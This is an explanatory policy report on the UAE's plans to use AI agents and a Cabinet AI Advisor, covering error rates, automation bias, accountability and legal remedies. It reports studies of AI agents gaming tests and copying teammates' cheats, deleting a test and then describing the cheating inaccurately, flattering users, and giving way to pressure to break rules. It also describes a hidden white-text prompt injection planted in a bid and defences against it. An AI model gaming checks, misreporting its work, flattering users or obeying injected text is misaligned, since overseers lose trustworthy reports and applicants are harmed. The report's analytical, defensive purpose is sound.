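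A better model is one way to get from 61% to 95%. Another is a check after each step that catches and corrects nine errors in ten, which would leave an error in only 1 step out of 1,000. Many such checks don't need AI. Ordinary software can confirm that a passport number has the right format or that a fee matches the official list.

Real errors often cluster. At 99% accuracy per step, 100,000 applications of 50 steps each would produce about 50,000 errors. If an unusual form of name confused the agent five times in each affected application, all the errors would fall in 10,000 applications and the other 90,000 would have none. More applications would be free of errors than if the errors were independent, but people with that form of name would have trouble every time they applied.

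### Would 32 advisers catch what one misses?

The same arithmetic can make a group of advisers look safer than it is. If three advisers each miss a serious flaw in a proposal one time in ten, and their errors are independent, all three miss it only one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if every miss has the same cause, such as import records that leave out re-exports, all three miss it one time in ten, the same rate as a single adviser.

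The UAE's 32 AI advisers may share one model and one list of approved sources, and probably only a few of them would be looking for any particular flaw. The chance that all 32 miss a flaw may therefore be higher than it would be for independent advisers. If 32 independent advisers each had a 10% chance of missing it, the chance that all of them would miss it would be 0.1 to the power of 32, which is effectively zero.

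In a more realistic mixed case, a shared cause might mislead every adviser 5% of the time, with separate mistakes bringing each one's total misses to 10%. All three advisers in a group of three would then miss the flaw about 5.01% of the time, compared with 5% for all 32 in a group of 32. The extra 29 advisers would barely reduce that risk, while adding the re-export records could remove much of the shared cause.

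Using models from different companies helps, but the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

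Agents can also copy one another's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated when they knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted but could see no work by teammates. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated.

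The cheating carried over to new work. Agents were given a new problem and could not see their teammates' work. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These experiments create conditions that encourage cheating, so their percentages would not apply directly to a ministry. But FedAI is meant to let entities share agents, and the 32 advisers may read one another's analyses. If one adviser estimated the fee's social cost by copying a figure from an unrelated study, it would be safer for the others to make their own estimates before seeing that one.

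### Do people correct AI advice?

The UAE's safeguard against unreliable AI is to have people make the decisions. This works only if they notice bad advice, and experiments suggest that people often do not, even with training.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult correct advice from ChatGPT, while the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average accuracy was about 85% with the correct advice and 73% with the faulty advice, even though the doctors knew the subject and could have ignored the AI. The sample was small.

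An older and larger experiment found a similar effect in business. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues recruited 758 management consultants. One task required them to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes, and the researchers designed it so that the AI would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60–70% of those with it. The group trained to use the AI did worst.

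Those experiments used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are far weaker than current models. Better models will make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in crowded images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the same applies to reading AI advice, officials will be more likely to miss an error when errors are rare.

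Officials do not accept all AI advice. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten and colleagues (2023) showed 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock system that directed them to possible crimes. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments, none of which showed people trusting an algorithm more than a human expert. In one, with 904 participants, people followed advice more readily when it matched a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not appear in a later experiment with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had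 relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so the civil servants may have been unusually alert.

The results seem to conflict because the tasks were different. The doctors and consultants had a hard problem and a plausible answer in front of them, while the police officers already had a view. Ministers will sometimes be in each position. A minister who knows little about recycling may accept a bad estimate, and one who has promised the fee in public may reject a good warning. Human control alone does not protect against either mistake.

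### When the AI agrees with the minister

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can make the second mistake more likely. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with an agreeable AI became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more, so satisfaction surveys would not expose the problem.

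Personal quarrels differ from Cabinet business, and some newer models may flatter less. Gray Swan now also tests for sycophancy, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen had a sycophancy rate of 17.0% in November.

Users can also get a model to break its rules. NPR asked five chatbots which candidates a voter should choose in New York. All five declined at first. Most gave way when the reporter said the user was "in a hurry", as ministers and their staff often are, and four eventually produced lists. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, said such a rule "has to work every time".

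The government could fairly easily test whether the Cabinet AI Advisor's answers depend on what ministers want. Officials would submit the recycling fee twice, once with a note saying the minister strongly supports it and once with a note saying he opposes it. The revenue estimate should be the same both times. If it changed, ministers would know that the system was responding to their views as well as to the evidence.

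### How can text in a document mislead an agent?

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text. Developers train it to treat the two differently, but nothing guarantees that it will. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, somebody who controls a document writes a sentence in it that the model follows as if it were an instruction.

A company bidding to supply laptops might add a line in white text on a white page saying that earlier checks had confirmed its bid as the best and that the agent should rank it first. An official would not see the line, but the agent would read it along with the prices and might follow the instruction.

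Some models resist these attacks much better than others. Faisal reported that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's tests, while attackers succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. That figure apparently counts any success within 15 attempts. The models rank quite differently on cheating, so an entity choosing a model for procurement has to look at both.

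The Cabinet AI Advisor's closed list of sources should keep out most hostile text. Agents that deal with the public cannot have such a list, because they must read whatever applicants and bidders send. A government entity can remove hidden text from a file before the agent reads it. It can also split the work so that the agent that reads bids can only enter prices and delivery dates in a table, and cannot send messages or approve payments. Hostile text might still make the agent record a false price, but an official could find the error by opening the bid.

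Misleading text can also be visible. Before the US elections, campaigns were writing web pages in the hope that chatbots would repeat them. An industry association could do the same with a flattering report on its recycling record. A rule against hidden instructions would not help, because the report contains only claims, and somebody has to judge them.

### Which checks work?

**Instructions** are the easiest remedy. In Kouremetis's tests, telling models in detail not to cheat, and warning them that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after being warned.

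**Independent second assessments** work best if the second assessor has not seen the first answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested ways of making people think before they accepted AI advice, such as having them decide before seeing it. Among 199 participants, these methods reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did. Participants also liked them least, which is a problem for a government that wants to move quickly.

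Using another AI as the assessor is faster, but rejecting a cheat doesn't always stop other agents from cheating. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. It would be better to remove rejected work from the shared record than to leave it there with a warning.

**Recorded reasons** help if the agent records what it does as it works. Asking it afterwards is much less useful. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. When asked about it later, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The coding agent that ticked off its tests had written in its working notes that it had removed one. An official could have found this from the notes and the list of deleted files, but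 not from the summary alone. The list is stronger evidence than the notes, which may leave out what really influenced the agent.

**Checking a sample of decisions** catches common errors much more easily than rare ones. If a serious error affects 1 application in 1,000, a random sample of 400 has a 33% chance of including at least one. A 95% chance would require a sample of about 3,000. Software that reads every record can catch some of the errors that samples miss. UK AISI, the British institute, used an AI monitor to look for cheating and compared its results with cases that people had found, but still treats its counts as minimums. NIST, the US standards institute, had people confirm the cheating its software detected, but warns that the software may have missed some.

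Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that neither human inspection nor AI judges are reliable enough alone. He therefore builds shortcuts into test tasks so that software can tell for certain when an agent has taken one. A ministry could similarly add invented applications with known flaws to an agent's test queue, and use the same applications to test the employees who approve the agent's work.

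A search can also miss incidents if it leaves out some of the records. Anthropic's first review of about 141,000 records missed one of its four incidents because it overlooked a set of records from tests that had internet access, although Claude had been told it was offline. The company found the omission only while gathering files for an outside evaluator. FedAI's planned control tower would have the same weakness if entities ran agents that were not on its list.

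**Staged autonomy** means letting an agent do more only as its record justifies doing so. The agent might first draft decisions, then complete steps that are easy to reverse, and later decide simple cases alone. No published government trial seems to have compared staged autonomy with a full launch, so the case for it rests mostly on common sense and arithmetic.

To be about 95% sure that serious errors affect fewer than 1 case in 1,000, an entity needs roughly 3,000 checked cases with no serious error. A service with 20,000 applications a year would have enough in about two months, but one with 500 would need six years, and the supplier would have replaced the model several times by then. Many small services should therefore keep requiring a person's approval indefinitely, regardless of the 50% target.

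### Could AI advice still be better than what it replaces?

These failures don't prove that the UAE would be better off without AI. Human staff also overlook re-exports, misread certificates and agree with their ministers. An official may have only an afternoon to review a proposal, while an AI can compare it with every relevant law. If the old process misses one serious flaw in five and the AI misses one in ten, refusing to use the AI would let through twice as many serious flaws.

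To test the AI fairly, the government could plant a known flaw in each of a set of archived proposals and randomly assign the proposals to officials working alone, the AI working alone, or officials working with the AI. Graders who did not know which group had produced each assessment would then mark it. To reliably distinguish a group that catches 80% of the flaws from one that catches 90%, the government would need about 200 proposals per group. This is feasible, since the Cabinet dealt with 70 international agreements at one meeting.

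The group with both officials and AI matters most because the government promises that arrangement, but it may not be the best of the three. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, probably because people overruled good advice as well as bad.

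As models improve, a minister's staff could therefore make some estimates worse by adjusting them. They would probably help more by checking which records the AI used, asking what it left out, and deciding how much a cheaper refrigerator matters compared with a cleaner landfill.

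## Who answers when the AI is wrong, and what can an affected person do?

A federal body that refuses someone a service has to answer for the refusal, and the person can complain to it and then go to court. UAE law does not seem to remove that right when an AI agent made the decision. But the federal data protection law, which lets people object to automated decisions and ask for a human review, does not apply to government bodies. The government has promised similar protection in published principles and a design guide, but it has not published a binding rule on which decisions a human must make.

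### Is AI a partner or an assistant?

When Sheikh Mohammed announced the Agentic AI Project in April 2026, he called AI the government's "executive partner", according to Dubai Media Office. AI would support decisions, evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time. Under the principle ANI reported from the August workshop, "Human leads, AI enables", a person is in charge.

Software has no money to pay compensation and no career to lose, so it can't share liability the way a business partner shares debts. If officials treat a decision as the joint work of a person and an agent, each official can blame the software, and no particular person answers for the mistake. Under the August principle, the person who leads should also answer. But an official could "lead" by approving every application, or by setting the rules once and letting an agent decide 10,000 applications, in which case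 the official may never have seen the one the agent got wrong.

The August principle did not replace the April one. The UAE Government's portal, in text dated 2 September, still describes AI systems that "make decisions and carry out authorised tasks", with human support when needed. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* suggested that using AI in executive decisions might test the August principle.

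No published rule seems to settle who answers for the AI's mistakes or what an affected person can do. As of mid-2026 the UAE had no standalone federal AI law, according to the law firm Al Tamimi & Company's *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data*, so general laws such as the penal code and the Civil Transactions Law apply.

*The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* (UAE Government, 2024) favours human control. It is presented as a "guiding framework" for protecting people's rights, and the government's web page on the charter stresses "the irreplaceable value of human judgment" in correcting errors and bias. But the law firm Latham & Watkins describes the charter as non-binding, so a person probably could not win a case just by showing that a ministry had ignored it.

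Under the August 2026 guide to designing agentic services, an assistant should explain the steps, get the user's approval before taking any action, and let the user ask questions, correct mistakes or object, Al Bayan reported. If an employee takes over, the assistant should pass on the full history of the request so the user doesn't have to explain it again.

An entity that followed the guide would prevent many disputes, but the guide is addressed to the teams that design services and does not seem to give users a right they can enforce. In June, Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* (2026) reported experts' warnings that governance had to move from policy documents to operational controls, a change the guide makes in part.

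### The data protection law and its exemptions

On paper, the UAE already has a good law on automated decisions. Under the UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021), people can ask which decisions about them came from automated processing, object to those that harm them or affect their legal position, and have a person review them. The definition of automated processing includes systems with "limited human supervision", so a company might not avoid these duties by having an employee click "approve".

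However, Article 2 exempts government data, government bodies that handle personal data, and personal data held by the security and judicial authorities. These exemptions cover nearly everything the Agentic AI Project does. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, still lists them. The exemptions also free ministries from the law's other duties, such as assessing the risks of a new technology before using it on sensitive data and telling people about a serious leak. Other laws may fill some of the gaps, such as those for health records.

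A private company that runs an agent for a ministry may also be exempt from the law when it handles the ministry's records. The law exempts government data, and the law firm CMS's *Introduction* to the law says the meaning of that term is unclear but presumes it includes government data held by third parties. Otherwise the company would seem to be covered, since it is not a government body and the law counts even government-owned companies as ordinary establishments.

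The law is weak even where it applies. The Cabinet was supposed to issue detailed regulations within six months of September 2021, but Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) reports that it had not done so by June 2026. Companies have six months to comply after the regulations are issued, so they have no deadline yet. A separate law, the UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law No. (44) of 2021* (2021), created a data office that was supposed to receive complaints, but the office never became fully operational.

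In June the government merged the data office, its AI office and the digital government section of the telecommunications regulator into a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data. The authority is to set standards and ensure that federal entities comply, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority*. Al Tamimi & Company noted that the authority's importance would depend on whether it received powers to make rules, supervise and enforce.

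Omar Al Olama, the AI minister whose team already approves systems for the Agentic AI Project, is to lead the authority. If the authority takes over complaint handling from the data office, he will be responsible for promoting AI agents, approving them and dealing with people they have harmed. A complaints unit that did not report to him would reduce this conflict of interest.

Data protection commissioners already issue decisions and impose penalties in the UAE's two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, according to Morgan Lewis. A customer of a bank in one of these zones may therefore have a better remedy for misuse of her data than someone using a ministry's website.

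### A nurse challenges a refusal

In the invented case described earlier, a nurse from Manila who now lives in the UAE has asked a federal ministry to recognise her degree. The ministry's agent confuses her university with a similarly named one that does not teach nursing, and refuses her application on 1 March 2027.

| Step | What she can expect | From whom | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for another look | Help from an employee, under the design guide | The ministry | Whether the employee can reverse the refusal |
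| Use the data protection law | Nothing, because the ministry is exempt | Nobody, or possibly a contractor | Whether a contractor's records are "government data" |
| File a formal grievance | A decision within 60 days, with reasons if it is a rejection | The ministry | Whether an objection made in a chat counts, and whether an agent may decide it |
| Go to court | A ruling on whether the refusal was lawful | The ministry, in the federal courts | Whether the agent's output is a final decision |
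| Claim compensation | Payment for proven losses | The ministry | Whether she can get the agent's logs as evidence |

Under the UAE Government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (42) of 2022 Promulgating the Civil Procedure Code* (2022), the first deadline for bringing a case is 60 days after she is notified of the refusal. Filing a formal grievance interrupts that period, and a new 60-day period begins when the ministry rejects the grievance. If the ministry does not answer within 60 days, its silence counts as a rejection, and she has to go to court without having received any reasons.

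The grievance stops the time limit for suing from running only if she files it under the procedures in the relevant legislation. An objection typed into Mira may not qualify. If she spent March and April typing objections into Mira, believing she had filed a grievance, she could lose her right to sue on 30 April. The government could prevent this by including the deadline and a link to the official form in every refusal.

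Litigants have disputed this deadline in court. In the UAE Ministry of Justice's *Cassation No. 18 of 2021*, a case under the federal law on human resources, the appellant argued that a lower court had wrongly rejected a claim as inadmissible even though the claimant had filed it within 60 days of hearing from an objections committee.

The civil procedure code also does not expressly require a person to decide the grievance. The ministry could give it to another agent, or even to the one that made the mistake. If that agent used the same list of universities, it would probably reject her again and give well-written reasons.

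Next, the nurse needs a decision that a court can review. Anis (2025), in *Administrative & Public Law*, explains that UAE courts define an administrative decision as an official expression of a public authority's intention, meant to have a legal effect. The courts generally don't review preliminary steps, such as a committee's recommendation that senior managers still have to approve.

If an employee signs the agent's refusal, the decision is clearly the ministry's. If the agent sends the refusal by itself, a court would probably still treat it as the ministry's, because the ministry chose to use the agent, but there seems to be no published judgment on this. The nurse would have a harder case if Mira wrongly told her she was not eligible and never submitted the application, because there would be no refusal for the court to cancel. She could still ask the court to order the ministry to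 consider her application, since judges can order an authority to perform a legal duty.

Only the federal courts in Abu Dhabi can hear her claim against a federal ministry. Her best ground, of those Anis lists, is probably a defect in the reason for the decision, because the decision depended on a false statement about her university. She could also argue that the ministry had no legal power to let software decide, and a court ruling on that question would be useful.

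Mira may speak to her in Tagalog, but the courts generally work in Arabic, so she would need an interpreter and probably a lawyer. Only people directly affected can sue, and outside groups cannot submit arguments. If the agent had made the same mistake with 300 other nurses, the judge might never find out. Courts tend to ask public bodies for relevant documents they hold, but this would help her only if the ministry had kept the agent's logs.

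A straightforward case takes about 6 to 12 months. If the nurse files a grievance immediately and the ministry does not answer, the whole process will take roughly 8 to 14 months. A court can suspend a decision that causes irreparable harm, but suspending a refusal would not give her a recognised degree, so she might be unable to work as a nurse in the meantime. To get compensation for her lost wages, she would have to prove that the decision was unlawful and caused the loss. The ministry would pay, and might then try to recover the money from its AI supplier.

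The government probably could not avoid judicial review by declaring an agent's decisions final. In August 2024 the Union Supreme Court ruled that everyone has a constitutional right to challenge a final administrative decision, and that no such decision may be shielded from judicial review, according to Mondaq's *Judicial review of health authority decisions*. The court cancelled a committee's finding of gross medical error after two lower courts had dismissed the case. Since judges can overturn a technical finding made by experts, they should also be able to overturn one made by software.

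The engineer from Kerala, who wants to renew his family's residence permits, may have a weaker position. Courts usually do not review sovereign decisions, such as those on defence, foreign affairs and treaties, but they do review decisions on licensing and tax. Anis does not list residence permits as an example of either kind. Control over who may live in a country is arguably a sovereign matter, so a remedy is less certain for residence permits, one of the services foreigners need most, than for licensing or tax.

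### Who can examine the Cabinet's use of AI?

The nurse at least knows that somebody refused her application. If the Cabinet AI Advisor gives bad advice on a law, the people affected will see the law but not the advice.

The Federal National Council can question ministers, so a member could ask how often the Cabinet rejects the AI's recommendations. The council can also debate general subjects and make recommendations of its own, and the Cabinet must give reasons if it rejects them. But under the constitution the Cabinet can prevent a debate by telling the council it would be against the federation's highest interests. Ministers could also cite the secrecy of Cabinet deliberations to refuse to show members what the AI recommended.

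The state auditor, the UAE Accountability Authority, checks how federal bodies spend public money. It could examine what the Cabinet AI Advisor cost and whether the government followed its own purchasing rules. To judge the quality of the advice, it would need people who understand both AI and policy, and access to confidential files. There seems to be no announcement of such an audit.

The courts can do less about a law than about an individual refusal. In the recycling fee example, an importer could challenge the fee he was charged, and the court hearing the case could refer the fee law to the Federal Supreme Court if its constitutionality were in doubt. But an AI system's overestimate of the revenue would not make the law unconstitutional. Judges also generally cannot review the international agreements that the Cabinet approves.

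Journalists depend mostly on what the government releases, and much of the local coverage repeats official text. They also risk prosecution under a 2021 law on rumours and cybercrime, which punishes people who publish false news online that contradicts official announcements. A reporter who received a leaked AI recommendation would have to be very sure it was genuine before publishing it.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because ministers need to discuss unfinished plans frankly. But without revealing any discussion, the government could publish yearly totals, such as how many proposals the system assessed, how often ministers didn't follow its recommendations, and how many of its forecasts were accurate.

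### The critics' case

Critics can argue that the project makes surveillance easier in a country where people have few ways to resist it. To renew the engineer's permits, Mira might use records of his job, his family, his wife's medical test and his fines. The data-sharing policy that the Cabinet approved in April makes it easier to link such records, though it promises to safeguard privacy and security. The data protection law bans reusing personal data for an incompatible purpose, but the ban does not bind ministries or apply to data held by the security authorities, so the law would not stop them from searching the linked records for people they considered troublesome.

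The digital rights group SMEX has criticised another exemption in the law, which lets the data office excuse businesses that do not process a "large" amount of personal data. The best-known evidence on surveillance comes from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which reported in 2016 that somebody had tried to install commercial spyware on the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist who is now in prison. Citizen Lab considered the UAE government the spyware's likely operator.

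That case did not involve records from government services, and there seems to be no public evidence that anyone has misused data from the Agentic AI Project. But the case does suggest that the authorities would be interested in such data, and because of the exemptions, the data protection law would not restrain them.

Political rights are also limited. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries on civil liberties, classifies the UAE as "Not Free". Nearly nine in ten residents are not citizens, so most people affected by the project cannot vote even for the Federal National Council. Many live on permits tied to their jobs. A worker who must renew a permit every two years may decide it is safer to accept a wrong decision than to sue the government.

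As a result, a low number of complaints would be poor evidence that agents treat foreigners fairly. The government would learn more by comparing the agents' error rates for citizens and foreigners.

### What defenders can say in reply

Defenders can point to the 92% satisfaction rate for priority services in 2025, which suggests that most users are happy with the government's existing online services. But the survey came before Mira, and average satisfaction can be high even if the small group of people whom the system refuses are unhappy.

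A better argument is that agents can reduce the power of individual officials. A clerk may be kinder to a British manager than to a Filipino nurse, or ask one of them for a document that the rules do not require. An agent can apply the same rules to both and keep a record of every step. Foreigners could gain the most. Many now pay typing centres, which are small shops that fill in official forms. An assistant that works in their own language could save them the fee.

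An applicant can try another clerk if the first makes a mistake, but an AI agent may repeat the mistake with everyone. Clerks also sometimes use their discretion to help, for example by accepting a document a day late. Agents would be an improvement if applicants could still reach an employee with the power to make exceptions.

The government has targets for secure infrastructure, and the new authority will also support cybersecurity. These measures protect people's data from criminals and foreign states, but they do not address critics' concern about what the government itself may do with the data.

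According to the UAE Cabinet, Maryam Al Hammadi said in her speech at Davos in January that the AI system for lawmaking would operate within controls that support equality, transparency, privacy and due process. Sumaya Al Hajeri, a policy fellow in the National Experts Program, said in an interview that governance should enable innovation and not be seen as a constraint on it (Alzaabi, 2026, *Human oversight, public trust key as AI can now act*). People are indeed more likely to use an agent if they know they can get its mistakes corrected. But some safeguards have to be constraints, such as a right to human review, which is useful because it slows the agent down when a person objects.

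### How does European law compare?

Al Tamimi & Company contrasts the UAE's approach with the EU's AI Act, a single law that imposes stricter duties on riskier systems. The Act classifies AI systems that help officials examine residence permit applications as "high-risk". An authority that uses one will have to assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and inform the applicants. The rules on oversight mention automation bias. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

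The main duties for systems of this kind were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Mira is due to open to the public nine months before the December 2027 date.

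So the two systems currently differ less than they appear to. The EU's law also excludes AI used only for national security, and it may exempt systems that do only narrow preparatory work, such as sorting documents, from the high-risk duties. Each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies.

Europeans also have protections beyond the AI Act under the EU's general data protection law, which has applied to most public bodies since 2018. It restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects, and it lets people complain to an independent regulator. The UAE's data protection exemption for government bodies is therefore a bigger difference from the EU than its lack of an AI law.

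The UAE could remove much of that difference by applying its own data protection law to federal services. The nurse could then demand that a person review the refusal. But under the law, people who agree in advance to automated processing lose the right to object to its results, although they seem to keep the right to a human review. Mira is supposed to ask for approval before every action. Unless the rules distinguished that approval from consent to automated processing, the nurse might give up her right to object just by letting Mira submit her application.
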